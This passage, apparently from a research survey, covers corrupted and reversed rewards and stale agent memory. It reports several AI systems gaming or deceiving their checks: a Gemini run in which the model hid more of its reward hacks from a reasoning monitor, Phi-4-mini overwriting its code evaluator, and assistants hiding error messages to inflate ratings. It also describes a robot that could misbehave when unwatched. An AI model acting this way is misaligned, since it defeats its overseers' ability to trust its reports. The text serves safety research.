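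Suppose the starting square, the edge goal and the corner goal in the two-goal grid each have a screen that shows the current value of the edge goal. That value used to be 1.0. The agent knows that at most one screen is broken, so it needs at least three screens to be sure of getting an answer.

| Screen at the start | Screen at the edge | Screen at the corner | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
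| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | The value has fallen to 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | The value is still 1.0 and the edge screen is broken |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | No screen | One screen is broken, but the agent cannot tell which |

An agent that saw only the edge screen would read 0.5 in all three rows. Two screens can be enough if they agree, since both would have to be broken to share an error.

The method relies on a correct limit on corruption. If all three screens get their values from one faulty program, they will show the same wrong number. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent cannot distinguish a world without corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way. In language-model training, other models often judge the answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites a study in which nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent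 votes. Nine judges could outvote four bad ones among them if their errors were independent, but a panel with about two effective votes cannot reliably outvote even one bad vote.

Everitt and colleagues assume that the true rewards and the corruption stay fixed, and they leave corruption that varies over time as an open problem. After a reversal, the agent therefore has to take all its readings after the change. If it read the start screen before the change and the edge screen afterwards, the readings would conflict even though both screens worked. Their proof lets the agent wander at random, so its upper bound on the time needed is very loose. For a world with three states, four actions and at most two expected steps between any two states, the bound is about 55,000 steps. An agent that planned its route would need far fewer.

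### Choosing at random among good options

An agent with no second source of information about reward can still limit the damage from a broken signal. Everitt and colleagues study quantilisation, in which the agent explores all the states, lists those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and picks one at random instead of choosing the one with the highest observed reward.

Suppose at most one of 100 states is corrupt, and at least ten have a reward of 0.9 or more. If $\delta$ is 0.9, the list has at least ten states. The chance of picking the corrupt one is at most 10%, and any other choice earns at least 0.9. The agent therefore earns at least $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ per step on average. An agent that instead picks the state with the highest observed reward may earn nothing, because that state may be the corrupt one.

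With $|S|$ states, the best threshold is $\delta = 1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, and the average regret per step is then at most

$$1 - \left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

In a simulation on a 25-square grid, one corrupt square showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, while four goal squares were worth 0.9 each. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.01. Quantilisation with a threshold of 0.8 had almost the same observed reward but a true reward of 0.77. Results varied widely between runs because each run settled on one square, sometimes the corrupt one. With only one goal square, quantilisation's average true reward was between 0.05 and 0.38, depending on the threshold.

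Quantilisation works because corrupt states are rare and good ones are common. If a fault inverts every reward, $q$ equals $|S|$ and the bound rises to 1, which guarantees nothing. The agent would then choose at random among states that are all bad.

### A flipped sign at OpenAI

An error of that kind happened at OpenAI in 2019, as Daniel Ziegler and colleagues reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue texts in ways that people rated highly, when a code change flipped the sign of the reward.

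The training objective also contained a penalty for departing too far from GPT-2's usual language. The bug flipped the sign of this penalty twice, so it still worked as intended. A single flip would have rewarded those departures and probably produced gibberish. Instead, the model learned to write fluent text with the lowest possible ratings. The human raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced only that.

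Ziegler and colleagues were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when it had finished. The reward itself was consistent, and the same values would have indicated success if the researchers had wanted text that people rated badly. The evidence of the problem was in the text, which the raters could read and rated correctly throughout. The researchers suggested giving raters a way to halt training, like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to stop the production line.

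### A misplaced penalty at Google

Some errors make a model look better on the measure its developers are watching. Google wanted to penalize its models for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* how Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning in one training run.

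Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell only from 89 to 80.

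Google cross-checked the model's reasoning against its solutions and found that it was cheating more, although the mentions alone would have suggested that it was cheating less. In a comparable run without the misplaced penalty, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused their decline. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

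### Learning from unreliable checkers

Developers often train language models with an automatic checker that compares each answer with a reference and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Gupta and Joshi review 58 studies of errors in such checkers. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers the checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers it rejects. If the errors are otherwise random, the average reward for an answer whose true reward is $r^*$ is

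$$\rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

The difference in reward between right and wrong answers is therefore $J$. $J$ is 1 for a perfect checker, 0.2 for one that flips 40% of its verdicts, 0 for a coin toss, and −1 for one that flips every verdict. Theory predicts that a model learns more slowly as $J$ falls towards zero and learns the wrong behaviour when $J$ is negative.

When researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, the model Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76% under correct rewards. When they flipped the rewards for half the questions, it did not learn. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong. In another study, negating a judge's scoring criteria cut a model's results from 23.4 to 2.9, while omitting some criteria did much less harm.

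Rare errors can be worse than frequent ones if the model learns to trigger them. In one experiment, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The rewards would have looked excellent during the collapse. In the same study, consulting a perfect checker on every tenth step did not prevent collapse. Consulting it on every second step did, but the model still kept using the trigger.

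### Rising scores with wrong labels

A developer cannot always detect a bad reward by testing the model on problems with known answers, because accuracy can rise even when the reward is wrong. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Spurious Rewards*, where they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured its improvement on MATH-500.

| What the training rewarded | Improvement, in percentage points |
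|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers that matched an incorrect label | 24.1 |
| Random answers | 21.4 |
| Answers in the right format | 13.8 |

A developer who saw a 24-point gain would have had little reason to suspect that every label was wrong. Random rewards have a $J$ of zero, so the model cannot have learned from them which answers were right and must have drawn on something it already had.

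Researchers disagree about how this happens. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the random-reward gains to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model's probabilities. The limit is proportional to a choice's current probability, so it restrains unlikely choices more than likely ones, whose probabilities have little room to rise in proportion. As a result, even random rewards can strengthen habits the model already favours. One such habit in this model was reasoning in computer code, which tends to give better answers.

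Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and correctly completed 54.6% of the problems from memory, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On problems it could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Other researchers argue that clipping is too weak to explain the effect and point to gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that training with random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy and does not extract information from the rewards.

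A newer experiment shows that random rewards can improve a model's accuracy in mathematics even when the training problems contain none. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave a version of OLMo-2 random rewards for its answers to strings of random text. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when each string was preceded by the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The outcome was very different without the instruction. The instruction alone seems to have prompted useful behaviour that random updates could strengthen.

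Wrong labels can still be harmful. In another study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, when every label was wrong and came from the model's own mistakes, accuracy was 9.8 points lower on average than with correct labels. The original finding also depends heavily on the model. Llama and earlier OLMo-2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers repeat a training run with random rewards, use more than one family of models and test on problems published after the model's training. If random rewards produce the same improvement, the improvement doesn't show whether the intended reward is right.

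The training reward is even weaker evidence. Some methods reward a model for agreeing with its own most common answer, which needs no external feedback. In one such run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another study, providing correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented such a collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems carefully rather than at random.

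### Deliberate corruption

In reward poisoning, an attacker deliberately alters a learner's rewards. Research on it shows that unusual-looking rewards are not a reliable sign of an attack. An attacker who stays within the normal range can produce rewards that could also have occurred without an attack. A test that uses only those rewards then has the same limits as in the two-world argument.

Many defences are therefore designed to limit the damage without identifying the attack. They assume a bound on the total corruption, the sum of the differences between true and observed rewards. Thodoris Lykouris, Vahab Mirrokni and Renato Paes Leme showed in 2018 that a bandit algorithm can keep learning under such corruption, with regret that grows in proportion to the total.

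Robustness of this kind makes a learner slower to accept a real change. If a reward falls from 1 to −1, each observation differs from the old value by 2. A learner designed to withstand a total corruption of 100 would have to treat the first 50 such observations as a possible attack. If the task has really changed, the learner loses reward on all 50.

The agent itself can also corrupt the reward signal. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. It learned to do so in 99.9% of its attempts and actually solved only 1.2% of the problems. Researchers then identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied shortcuts, and reduced the reward for attempts in which the pattern was strong. Cheating fell to 24.9% and real success rose to 12.0%. The pattern is a useful internal signal, but the researchers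 had to supply examples of shortcuts to find it.

### When the evaluator cannot see the change

All these safeguards ultimately depend on someone who knows the true reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when human evaluators see only part of what the agent did. In its main example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user. If the user sees no error, the installation may have worked, or the assistant may have hidden a failure.

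Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one −1. A user who sees an error knows that the installation failed. A user who sees none believes there is an 80% chance of success, so the run looks worth

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6$$

If the assistant hides the error after a failure, the true value is still −1, but the apparent value rises from −1 to 0.6. Lang and colleagues model a person's choice between two runs with a function of the difference in apparent value:

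$$P(\text{prefers run 1}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(V_1-V_2)}}$$

Here $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the apparent values and $\beta$ measures how consistently the user chooses the better-looking run. With $\beta = 1$, the user would prefer the hidden failure to the visible one 83% of the time, and training on those choices teaches the assistant to hide errors.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which the agent accepts a real loss to make a good impression, for example by filling its output with detailed logs the user did not need. They prove that if observations contain no randomness and training settles on a policy worse than the true best one, that policy must show at least one of these faults.

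A hidden reversal makes the evaluator's job harder. With the misdirected dinner payment, the user may see only a message that the payment went through. That message is the same before and after the phone number changes hands, so the user keeps approving. The true reward has flipped, but the reward the agent receives has not, so it gives the agent no evidence of the change.

The agent may even see more than the user does. If the payment service showed it the account holder's new name, it could work out that something was wrong. But a warning might get a lower rating than a simple confirmation, and training on ratings would then discourage the agent from giving warnings.

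According to Lang and colleagues, a learning method with an accurate model of the evaluator's observations and beliefs can sometimes correct for what the evaluator cannot see. It can then recover the true value of every run, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choice of policy. In other cases, several sets of possible true values fit all the feedback equally well, and a policy that is good under one can be arbitrarily bad under another. More feedback of the same kind cannot resolve this ambiguity. In the dinner payment example, showing the user the name on the account would resolve it, because paying a stranger would no longer look the same as paying the friend.

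## How can an agent test old experience, and what does testing cost?

An agent can check whether its old experience still holds without waiting for a user to notice a mistake. It can repeat an action, look up the facts behind a note, or pay to see a reward that is usually hidden. These tests detect different changes, and each takes time or money away from the task.

### Repeating an action

GLOVE, the method of Yin and Du, treats every stored experience as a guess about how the environment behaves now. Each record contains a state $s$, an action $a$ and the outcome $s'$. After every new action, GLOVE finds the earlier records with the same state and action and calculates each outcome's share of them, $\hat Q(s' \mid s, a)$. A new outcome is surprising if its share is below a threshold:

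$$\hat Q(s' \mid s, a) < \epsilon$$

Suppose the agent in the two-goal grid has 20 records of stepping onto the edge goal, all with a reward of 1.0, and the threshold is 0.05. After the swap, the agent reads a reward of 0.5 there. None of the 20 records has that outcome, so it is surprising.

In a noisy environment, an outcome's share of a small number of records is an unreliable estimate of its probability. Yin and Du prove that with $n$ records, the share is within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the true probability with confidence $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence, this margin is 0.30 for 20 records and 0.10 for 200. A fairly common outcome may therefore be missing from a small set of records by chance. To avoid false alarms, GLOVE can wait until the same state and action have given surprising outcomes several times in a row, but this delays its response to a real change.

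The agent then repeats the action from the same state a set number of times. GLOVE replaces the old records for that state and action with the new outcomes and leaves the rest of the memory unchanged.

The number of repeats, $\alpha$, depends on how precisely the agent needs to know the new probabilities. Let $K$ be the number of possible outcomes and $\eta$ the allowed error, which is the sum of the differences between the estimated and true probabilities. For a confidence of $1-\delta$, it is enough that

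$$\alpha \geq \frac{2\big(K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}{\eta^2}$$

With two outcomes, an error of 0.2 and a confidence of 95%, this gives

$$\frac{2\,(1.386 + 2.996)}{0.04} \approx 219$$

The agent therefore needs about 220 trials to know each probability to within 0.1. Halving the error would take about 880. In a deterministic world, where an action always has the same outcome, one trial is enough.

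The formula is conservative, since the usual normal approximation gives about 100 trials for the same precision. An agent that knows which two rules are possible needs far fewer. In the reversal task, four missing rewards in a row were enough. The extra trials are needed when the agent assumes nothing about the new probabilities. In practice, GLOVE starts with a few repeats and adds more only if the results keep conflicting.

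An agent cannot repeat an action just to test it if each trial sends money to a stranger. For such cases, GLOVE hides the contradicted records and waits until the agent meets the same situation again in its ordinary work. This slows recovery. In a test where the frozen lake changed twice, the agent recovered at episodes 32 and 54, compared with 26 and 45 when it could repeat actions immediately. Yin and Du also used the slower version on a wheeled robot that had to find a blue block in a cardboard maze. After they swapped the blue and green blocks, the robot's camera showed a green block at the remembered place, and the robot corrected its memory.

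### What the goal swap showed

Yin and Du tested four kinds of memory on hidden changes. Plain retrieval looks up past experiences in the same state. MemoryBank gives older experiences less weight, Voyager refines its entries using feedback, and Generative Agents writes general insights from its experiences. The table gives GPT-4o's scores before and after each change.

| Memory | Goal swap, without GLOVE | Goal swap, with GLOVE | "Warm color", without GLOVE | "Warm color", with GLOVE |
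|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 0 | Not tested | 82.5 → 87.5 | Not tested |
| Plain retrieval | 47.5 → 50 | 35 → 97.5 | 100 → 75 | 97.5 → 93.8 |
| MemoryBank | 62.5 → 57.5 | 67.5 → 97.5 | 100 → 81.2 | 98.8 → 98.8 |
| Voyager | 67.5 → 50 | 40 → 97.5 | 98.8 → 75 | 98.8 → 98.8 |
| Generative Agents | 62.5 → 50 | 62.5 → 92.5 | 98.8 → 75 | 98.8 → 75 |

Yin and Du call the goal swap a reward reversal, although no reward changes sign. The plain agent's score barely changed, from 47.5 to 50. Each score covers 20 rounds. If 100 means reaching the better goal every time, an agent could score 50 either by always reaching the lesser goal or by reaching the better goal in half the rounds and no goal in the others, so the totals don't show how much harm the stale experience did.

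The results for other models raise a further problem. The next table averages the goal-swap scores over the four kinds of memory.

| Model | Without GLOVE | With GLOVE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.1 → 52.5 | 12.5 → 87.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.4 → 96.2 | 40.0 → 97.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.6 → 97.5 | 41.9 → 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 88.8 → 46.9 | 85.0 → 47.5 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0 → 51.9 | 51.2 → 96.2 |
| Grok-3 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 33.8 → 98.8 |
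| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.9 → 75.6 | 27.5 → 95.6 |

For five of the seven models, the average score rose after the swap even without GLOVE. This would happen if an agent had settled on the lower-reward goal and kept going there after it became the better one. For such an agent, the swap isn't a reversal, because it raises the reward for what the agent already does.

Qwen3-30B had clearly found the better goal before the swap. With plain retrieval, its score then fell from 90 to 50, which is what an agent would earn by still going to that same goal in every round. This is the clearest case of stale experience in the set. GLOVE did not help, since the score with it was also 50 after the swap.

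One possible reason is that GLOVE corrects the record only for the goal the agent visits, not for the goal it avoids. In a case that Yin and Du describe, the corrected memory listed 0.5 for both routes. The agent noticed that neither gave a full score and explored further, which it would have had no reason to do if it had accepted 0.5. It eventually found the goal that was now worth 1.0.

The shopping test gives clearer evidence that memory can do harm. After the meaning of "warm color" changed from yellow to red, every agent with memory but without GLOVE scored lower than the agent with no memory. The recurring score of 75 probably reflects partial credit for an item that is right except for its colour. GLOVE recovered most or all of the loss for three kinds of memory but none of it for Generative Agents. Qwen3-30B scored 75 before the change and 100 afterwards, with every kind of memory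 and without memory, which suggests that it bought red items both times.

Yin and Du repeated only one experiment often enough to test for statistical significance, and it involved a visible change, so small differences in these tables mean little. With both hidden changes, the agent could still see a score. Without one, its new outcomes would match its old records and GLOVE would never start a test, a limit Yin and Du concede.

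### Replacing old records is not always enough

An agent could simply overwrite old records with new ones. Yin and Du compared GLOVE with six rules of this kind, using Qwen3-30B and a lake whose holes moved twice, a visible change. After the first move, keeping only the latest outcome worked as well as GLOVE, and both succeeded in 16 of 20 episodes. After the second, GLOVE succeeded 15 times, a rule that cleared the whole memory every 30 steps succeeded 7 times, and the other five rules never succeeded.

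The five rules failed because the first move put a hole below a certain square and the second removed it. An agent with a record of the hole avoided stepping there, so it never got the outcome that would have corrected the record. Clearing the whole memory let the agent try that step again but also erased records that were still correct.

Yin and Du say that GLOVE avoids this trap by testing suspect records even when the agent avoids the action. But their published algorithm starts a test only after the agent's latest action gives a surprising result. So it is unclear how GLOVE came to retest the avoided step, or whether it would find other dormant changes.

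The tests add a lot of work after a change. In the web shop, an agent using MemoryBank took 128 steps after the first visible change and 136 after the second. With GLOVE, it took 254 and 419 steps, of which 86 and 151 were direct tests. Before the changes, GLOVE added only two steps to MemoryBank's 116. GLOVE also raised the success rate from 20% to 90% after the first change and from 20% to 85% after the second.

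The amount of testing also depends on which situations the agent treats as the same. When GLOVE ignored all product attributes in matching web pages, it wrongly treated ordinary differences between products as changes and used 39 steps per episode on tests. When it kept some or all of the attributes, it used about 1.5 steps per episode on tests, and the average reward was higher.

### Testing general rules

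GLOVE tests individual records, but an agent can also form general rules from its experience. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) stores rules of the form "when condition C holds, action A produces outcome Y". In most of the paper's tests, a rule may guide the agent only after it has held in at least two episodes and with two different objects. At least one of those observations must come from a decision that the rule did not influence, which makes it harder for a rule to confirm itself. Counterexamples narrow a rule's scope, suspend it or retire it.

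Wang and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with a locked door and three keys. The red key matches the door but does not open it. The blue key opens it for the first 20 episodes and the green key for the next 20, and the agent is not told about the switch. In the two harder versions, the agent also has to discover odd conditions, such as a box it can lift only when the door is shut.

| Version | No learned rules, before → after the switch | EvoBelief, before → after the switch |
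|---|---|---|
| Hard, conditions on lifting the box | 0% → 0% | 62% → 95% |
| Hard, conditions on opening the door | 2% → 0% | 78% → 82% |
| Easier | 48% → 50% | 83% → 78% |

EvoBelief's agent did worse in the early episodes of the harder versions partly because it was spending steps on experiments. It has only 24 steps per episode, so an experiment can leave it too few to finish the task. It therefore runs one only if the result could change its next decision. Without experiments, its success stayed at the level of the agent with no learned rules.

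Here the transition dynamics change, and the agent can see that the door stays shut. The same procedure would work for a rule that predicts a reward, if the agent could see the reward. It would not detect a change in the value of opening the door.

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, test lessons before the agent stores them. They try each lesson on 8 tasks where it should help, 16 that could show it is too broad and 16 that the agent could already do. The agent keeps the lesson only if it helps enough, does almost no damage to old skills and fails on at most 5% of the tasks that check whether it is too broad. One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so a single failure on those tasks blocks the lesson unless the agent can narrow it and the narrower version passes a second round.

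Without the 16 tasks designed to expose a lesson, the share of harmful lessons among those stored rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. But testing could take 240 runs after each episode, because the agent may consider three lessons and has to run every task with and without each one.

The method also needs an external checker to score the runs. When Tang and colleagues used a language model's judgement to decide which lessons to keep, success on a set of web tasks fell from 39.8% to 36.7%. After a reward reversal, a checker that still used the old criteria would treat a correct new lesson as damage to old skills and reject it.

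### Looking up the facts behind a note

For the dinner payment, the agent does not have to repeat anything. It can look up the phone number again before it sends the money. Ren and Zhang build this step into the memory itself. Their Derivation-Certificate Memory (DCM) stores each note with a certificate, which is a list of read-only queries $f_1, \dots, f_r$ and the answers $v_1, \dots, v_r$ they gave when the agent wrote the note. Before reusing the note in the current world $W$, the program runs the queries again and accepts the note only if

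$$f_j(W) = v_j \quad \text{for every } j$$

For the payment, the certificate records which contact the number belongs to and that contact's email address. If the number now belongs to someone else, the check fails and the agent solves the task from scratch. The queries do not use the language model, so they usually take little compute.

Before it runs them, DCM also checks that the stored answer follows from the stored facts. This catches notes that contradict their own certificates, including notes planted by an attacker. In a small test with eight tasks, each run in a stable and a changing world, it rejected all 16 planted notes.

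Ren and Zhang tested DCM on StaleWorld, a benchmark of 787 tasks in simulated apps for payments, music, messages and notes. An agent attempts each task six times. In one version of the world, the relevant database entries change without notice after the third attempt, and in the other, nothing relevant changes. Plain retrieval's success on the last three attempts was 0.834 in the unchanged version and 0.184 in the changed one. Both versions use the same tasks, so task difficulty does not explain the drop.

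The first three attempts serve as a further control. From the first three attempts to the last three, success with plain retrieval rose by 4.8 percentage points in the stable world and fell by 60.0 in the changed one. The change therefore lowered success by 64.8 points relative to the stable world.

The next table covers the last three attempts at 700 of the tasks, nearly all of which had handwritten certificates. The cost index adds 1 for each app call, 5 for each language model call, and 1 for every 1,000 tokens (word fragments) the model reads or writes.

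| Method | Success, stable world | Success, changed world | Cost per success, changed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 72% | 69% | 219 |
| Plain retrieval | 83% | 18% | 379 |
| DCM | 81% | 71% | 163 |
| Perfect knowledge of which notes are stale | 81% | 72% | 127 |

DCM rejected all 537 certificates that the change had made invalid. None of the 4,615 notes it accepted in the full benchmark was stale. It did slightly worse in the changed world mainly because the agent had to solve tasks again and sometimes ran out of steps.

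On tasks that required an action, such as a payment, plain retrieval succeeded slightly more often than DCM after the change (43% against 41%). But it acted on the wrong target in 143 of 849 attempts, while DCM did so once. A developer who compared only success rates would have missed this difference and preferred plain retrieval.

DCM stored a note only after the benchmark confirmed that the attempt had succeeded, but a deployed agent often has no such confirmation. When Ren and Zhang dropped this requirement, success after the change was 72%, so the method did not depend on it in these tests. The check on stored answers blocked many bad notes in the same tests.

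### Costs and blind spots of certificates

A check is worthwhile only if it costs less than it saves. Let $p$ be the probability that a note is still valid. Checking it costs $C_{\text{verify}}$, reusing it $C_{\text{reuse}}$ and solving the task afresh $C_{\text{solve}}$. An agent that checks first pays on average

$$C_{\text{verify}} + p\,C_{\text{reuse}} + (1-p)\,C_{\text{solve}}$$

This is less than $C_{\text{solve}}$ when

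$$C_{\text{verify}} < p\,(C_{\text{solve}} - C_{\text{reuse}})$$

If solving a task from scratch takes 100 units of work, reusing a note takes 10 and checking the note takes 9, then checking first takes less work on average than solving from scratch when the note has more than a 10% chance of being valid.

Some answers depend on so many facts that checking those facts is as much work as starting again. In a simpler simulation, Ren and Zhang found that certificates nearly halved the cost of answering questions that depended on one or a few facts. For totals over many entries, checking a remembered answer cost the same as solving the question again, 11.52 in both cases.

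A shorter certificate takes fewer queries to check but may miss a change. To check which song a user has played most, DCM re-reads the list of songs and the play counts of the former top three. If a song from outside the former top three moves to first place, the list and those three counts can stay the same. Ren and Zhang constructed 18 changes of this kind, and the short certificates missed every one. Certificates that covered all the songs or other items caught all 18 but took an average of 27.6 queries instead of 8.8.

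Someone also has to decide which facts matter. In another version of DCM, the language model does this by writing the certificate itself. On 87 tasks without handwritten certificates, this version rejected 34 of the 37 invalid notes at the first attempt after the change. It succeeded 56% of the time, about the same as with no memory, but each success cost 23% less.

The choice of facts also protects DCM from false alarms. When Ren and Zhang changed only irrelevant entries in the same apps, DCM rejected no notes in 3,271 checks.

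Expiry dates are a simpler alternative that needs no certificates. In a test with several changes at irregular times, notes that expired after two, three or four episodes gave success rates of 66% to 70% after the changes. A version of DCM that also reuses stored action sequences reached 89% with less effort. The shortest expiry time wasted the most effort when nothing was changing, and the longest left the largest number of outdated notes in use.

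A read-only query also cannot show what a new action will do, so it may miss a change like the reversed priority scale in *Experience Rot*.

### Facts do not show what is wanted

In StaleWorld, only facts in the databases change, and the user always wants the same thing. Suppose the shopping agent has a note to buy a certain yellow shirt when the user asks for a warm colour. The note's certificate might record that the shirt is yellow, in stock and within the budget. After "warm" comes to mean red, all of this is still true, so the check passes and the agent buys the wrong shirt.

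Even a more thorough certificate could fail to detect a change in the reward function, because certificates compare facts about the world, and those facts can all stay the same when the rewards change. In the two-goal grid, an agent could confirm the position of every hole and both goals without learning that the goals had swapped values.

A certificate can cover the reward only if the agent can read a record of it, such as a screen that shows each goal's value or a file of the user's preferences. If the user's preferences change but the file is not updated, the check still passes. The agent would have to ask the user, which takes up the user's time.

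### Paying to see the reward

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) treats seeing the reward as part of the agent's task. Its framework adds to the usual environment a monitor with its own states, actions and rewards. At each step, the agent chooses one action for the environment and one for the monitor, such as "ask for the reward" or "don't ask". This framework underlies the earlier examples of the supervisor who leaves the room and the button that turns monitoring on.

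The environment always produces a reward $r^e_t$, but the agent sees only what the monitor passes on:

$$\hat r^e_t \sim M(r^e_t,\, s^m_t,\, a^m_t)$$

Here $s^m_t$ and $a^m_t$ are the monitor's state and the agent's monitoring action. The result may be the true reward, a distorted one or a blank. The monitor also gives a reward of its own, $r^m_t$, which is negative if asking has a price. The agent's goal is to maximise

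$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\,(r^e_t + r^m_t)$$

This sum includes all the true rewards, even those the agent never sees. Parisi and colleagues give the example of a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. The owner isn't there to complain, and the floor may dry before they return, but the spill still counts against the robot. A robot that treated silence as approval could learn to spill water when nobody is watching.

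The robot can plan its actions according to when the monitor reveals the reward. It might try unfamiliar chores while the owner is at home to comment and be more careful at other times. It might also test old experience while the owner is home, since a probe gives more information for the same effort when the reward is visible.

Parisi and colleagues assume a fixed reward function, so an agent that has learned all the rewards has no reason to keep accepting a penalty to observe them. If the reward can reverse, the agent has to keep observing it despite the penalty. If the monitor may also distort the reward, the agent has to decide whether the task has changed or the signal is distorted.

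If the monitor returns a blank whatever the agent does, the problem is hopeless, because the agent can't learn anything about the reward. If the monitor covers only some situations, the agent can check it and still miss a change in the others, as with the unmonitored plants.

### How often to check

Suppose an agent has two actions. One earns $v$ per step, the other loses $v$, and at each step they swap rewards with probability $h$. The agent can check at any time which action currently earns $v$. A check is always accurate, takes no time and subtracts $c$ from the agent's total reward.

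The expected reward $k$ steps after a check is $v(1-2h)^k$, as in the earlier calculation. While $hk$ is small, this is about $v(1-2hk)$, so the agent loses about $2hvk$ at that step. Over an interval of $n$ steps, the average loss is about $hvn$ per step. The checks themselves cost $c/n$ per step, so the total is

$$\frac{c}{n} + hvn$$

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. The total is smallest when the two are equal:

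$$n = \sqrt{\frac{c}{hv}}$$

With $h = 0.01$, $v = 1$ and $c = 5$, the agent should check about every 22 steps. The table shows the exact averages per step for several intervals.

| Steps between checks | Cost of checks | Reward lost to reversals | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 22 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
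| Never | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The exact optimum is 26 steps, because the approximation slightly overstates the loss over longer intervals. The difference in net reward is less than 1%.

The approximation fails when each check reduces the agent's reward by a large amount. As calculated earlier, the expected rewards after a single check sum to at most $v/(2h)$, or 50 in this example. If a check reduces reward by more than that, the agent should never check, but the formula still gives an interval.

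A reversal may also do more or less harm than a change of sign. If following the outdated policy costs the agent $\ell$ per step, the best interval is about

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{h\ell}}$$

A full sign reversal has $\ell = 2v$, which gives the first formula. In the two-goal grid, an agent that keeps heading for the edge after the swap loses about 0.25 per trip. If the goals have a 1% chance of swapping before each trip and the agent loses 0.05 each time it turns on the score display, it should turn the display on about every six trips.

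Suppose a misdirected dinner payment costs $40, the phone number has a 0.1% chance of being reassigned between payments, and a lookup costs one cent. The formula gives an interval of 0.7 payments between lookups. Since that is less than one payment, the agent should look up the number every time, as it does with a certificate.

The schedule depends on $h$, which the agent rarely knows. A moderate error does little harm. If the agent's estimate of $h$ is four times too high or too low, its interval is wrong by a factor of two and its total loss is about 25% above the minimum. The agent can improve its estimate by recording the results of its checks, but only slowly. Even if $h$ is 0.01, ten consecutive checks 22 steps apart will all find the reward unchanged about 14% of the time.
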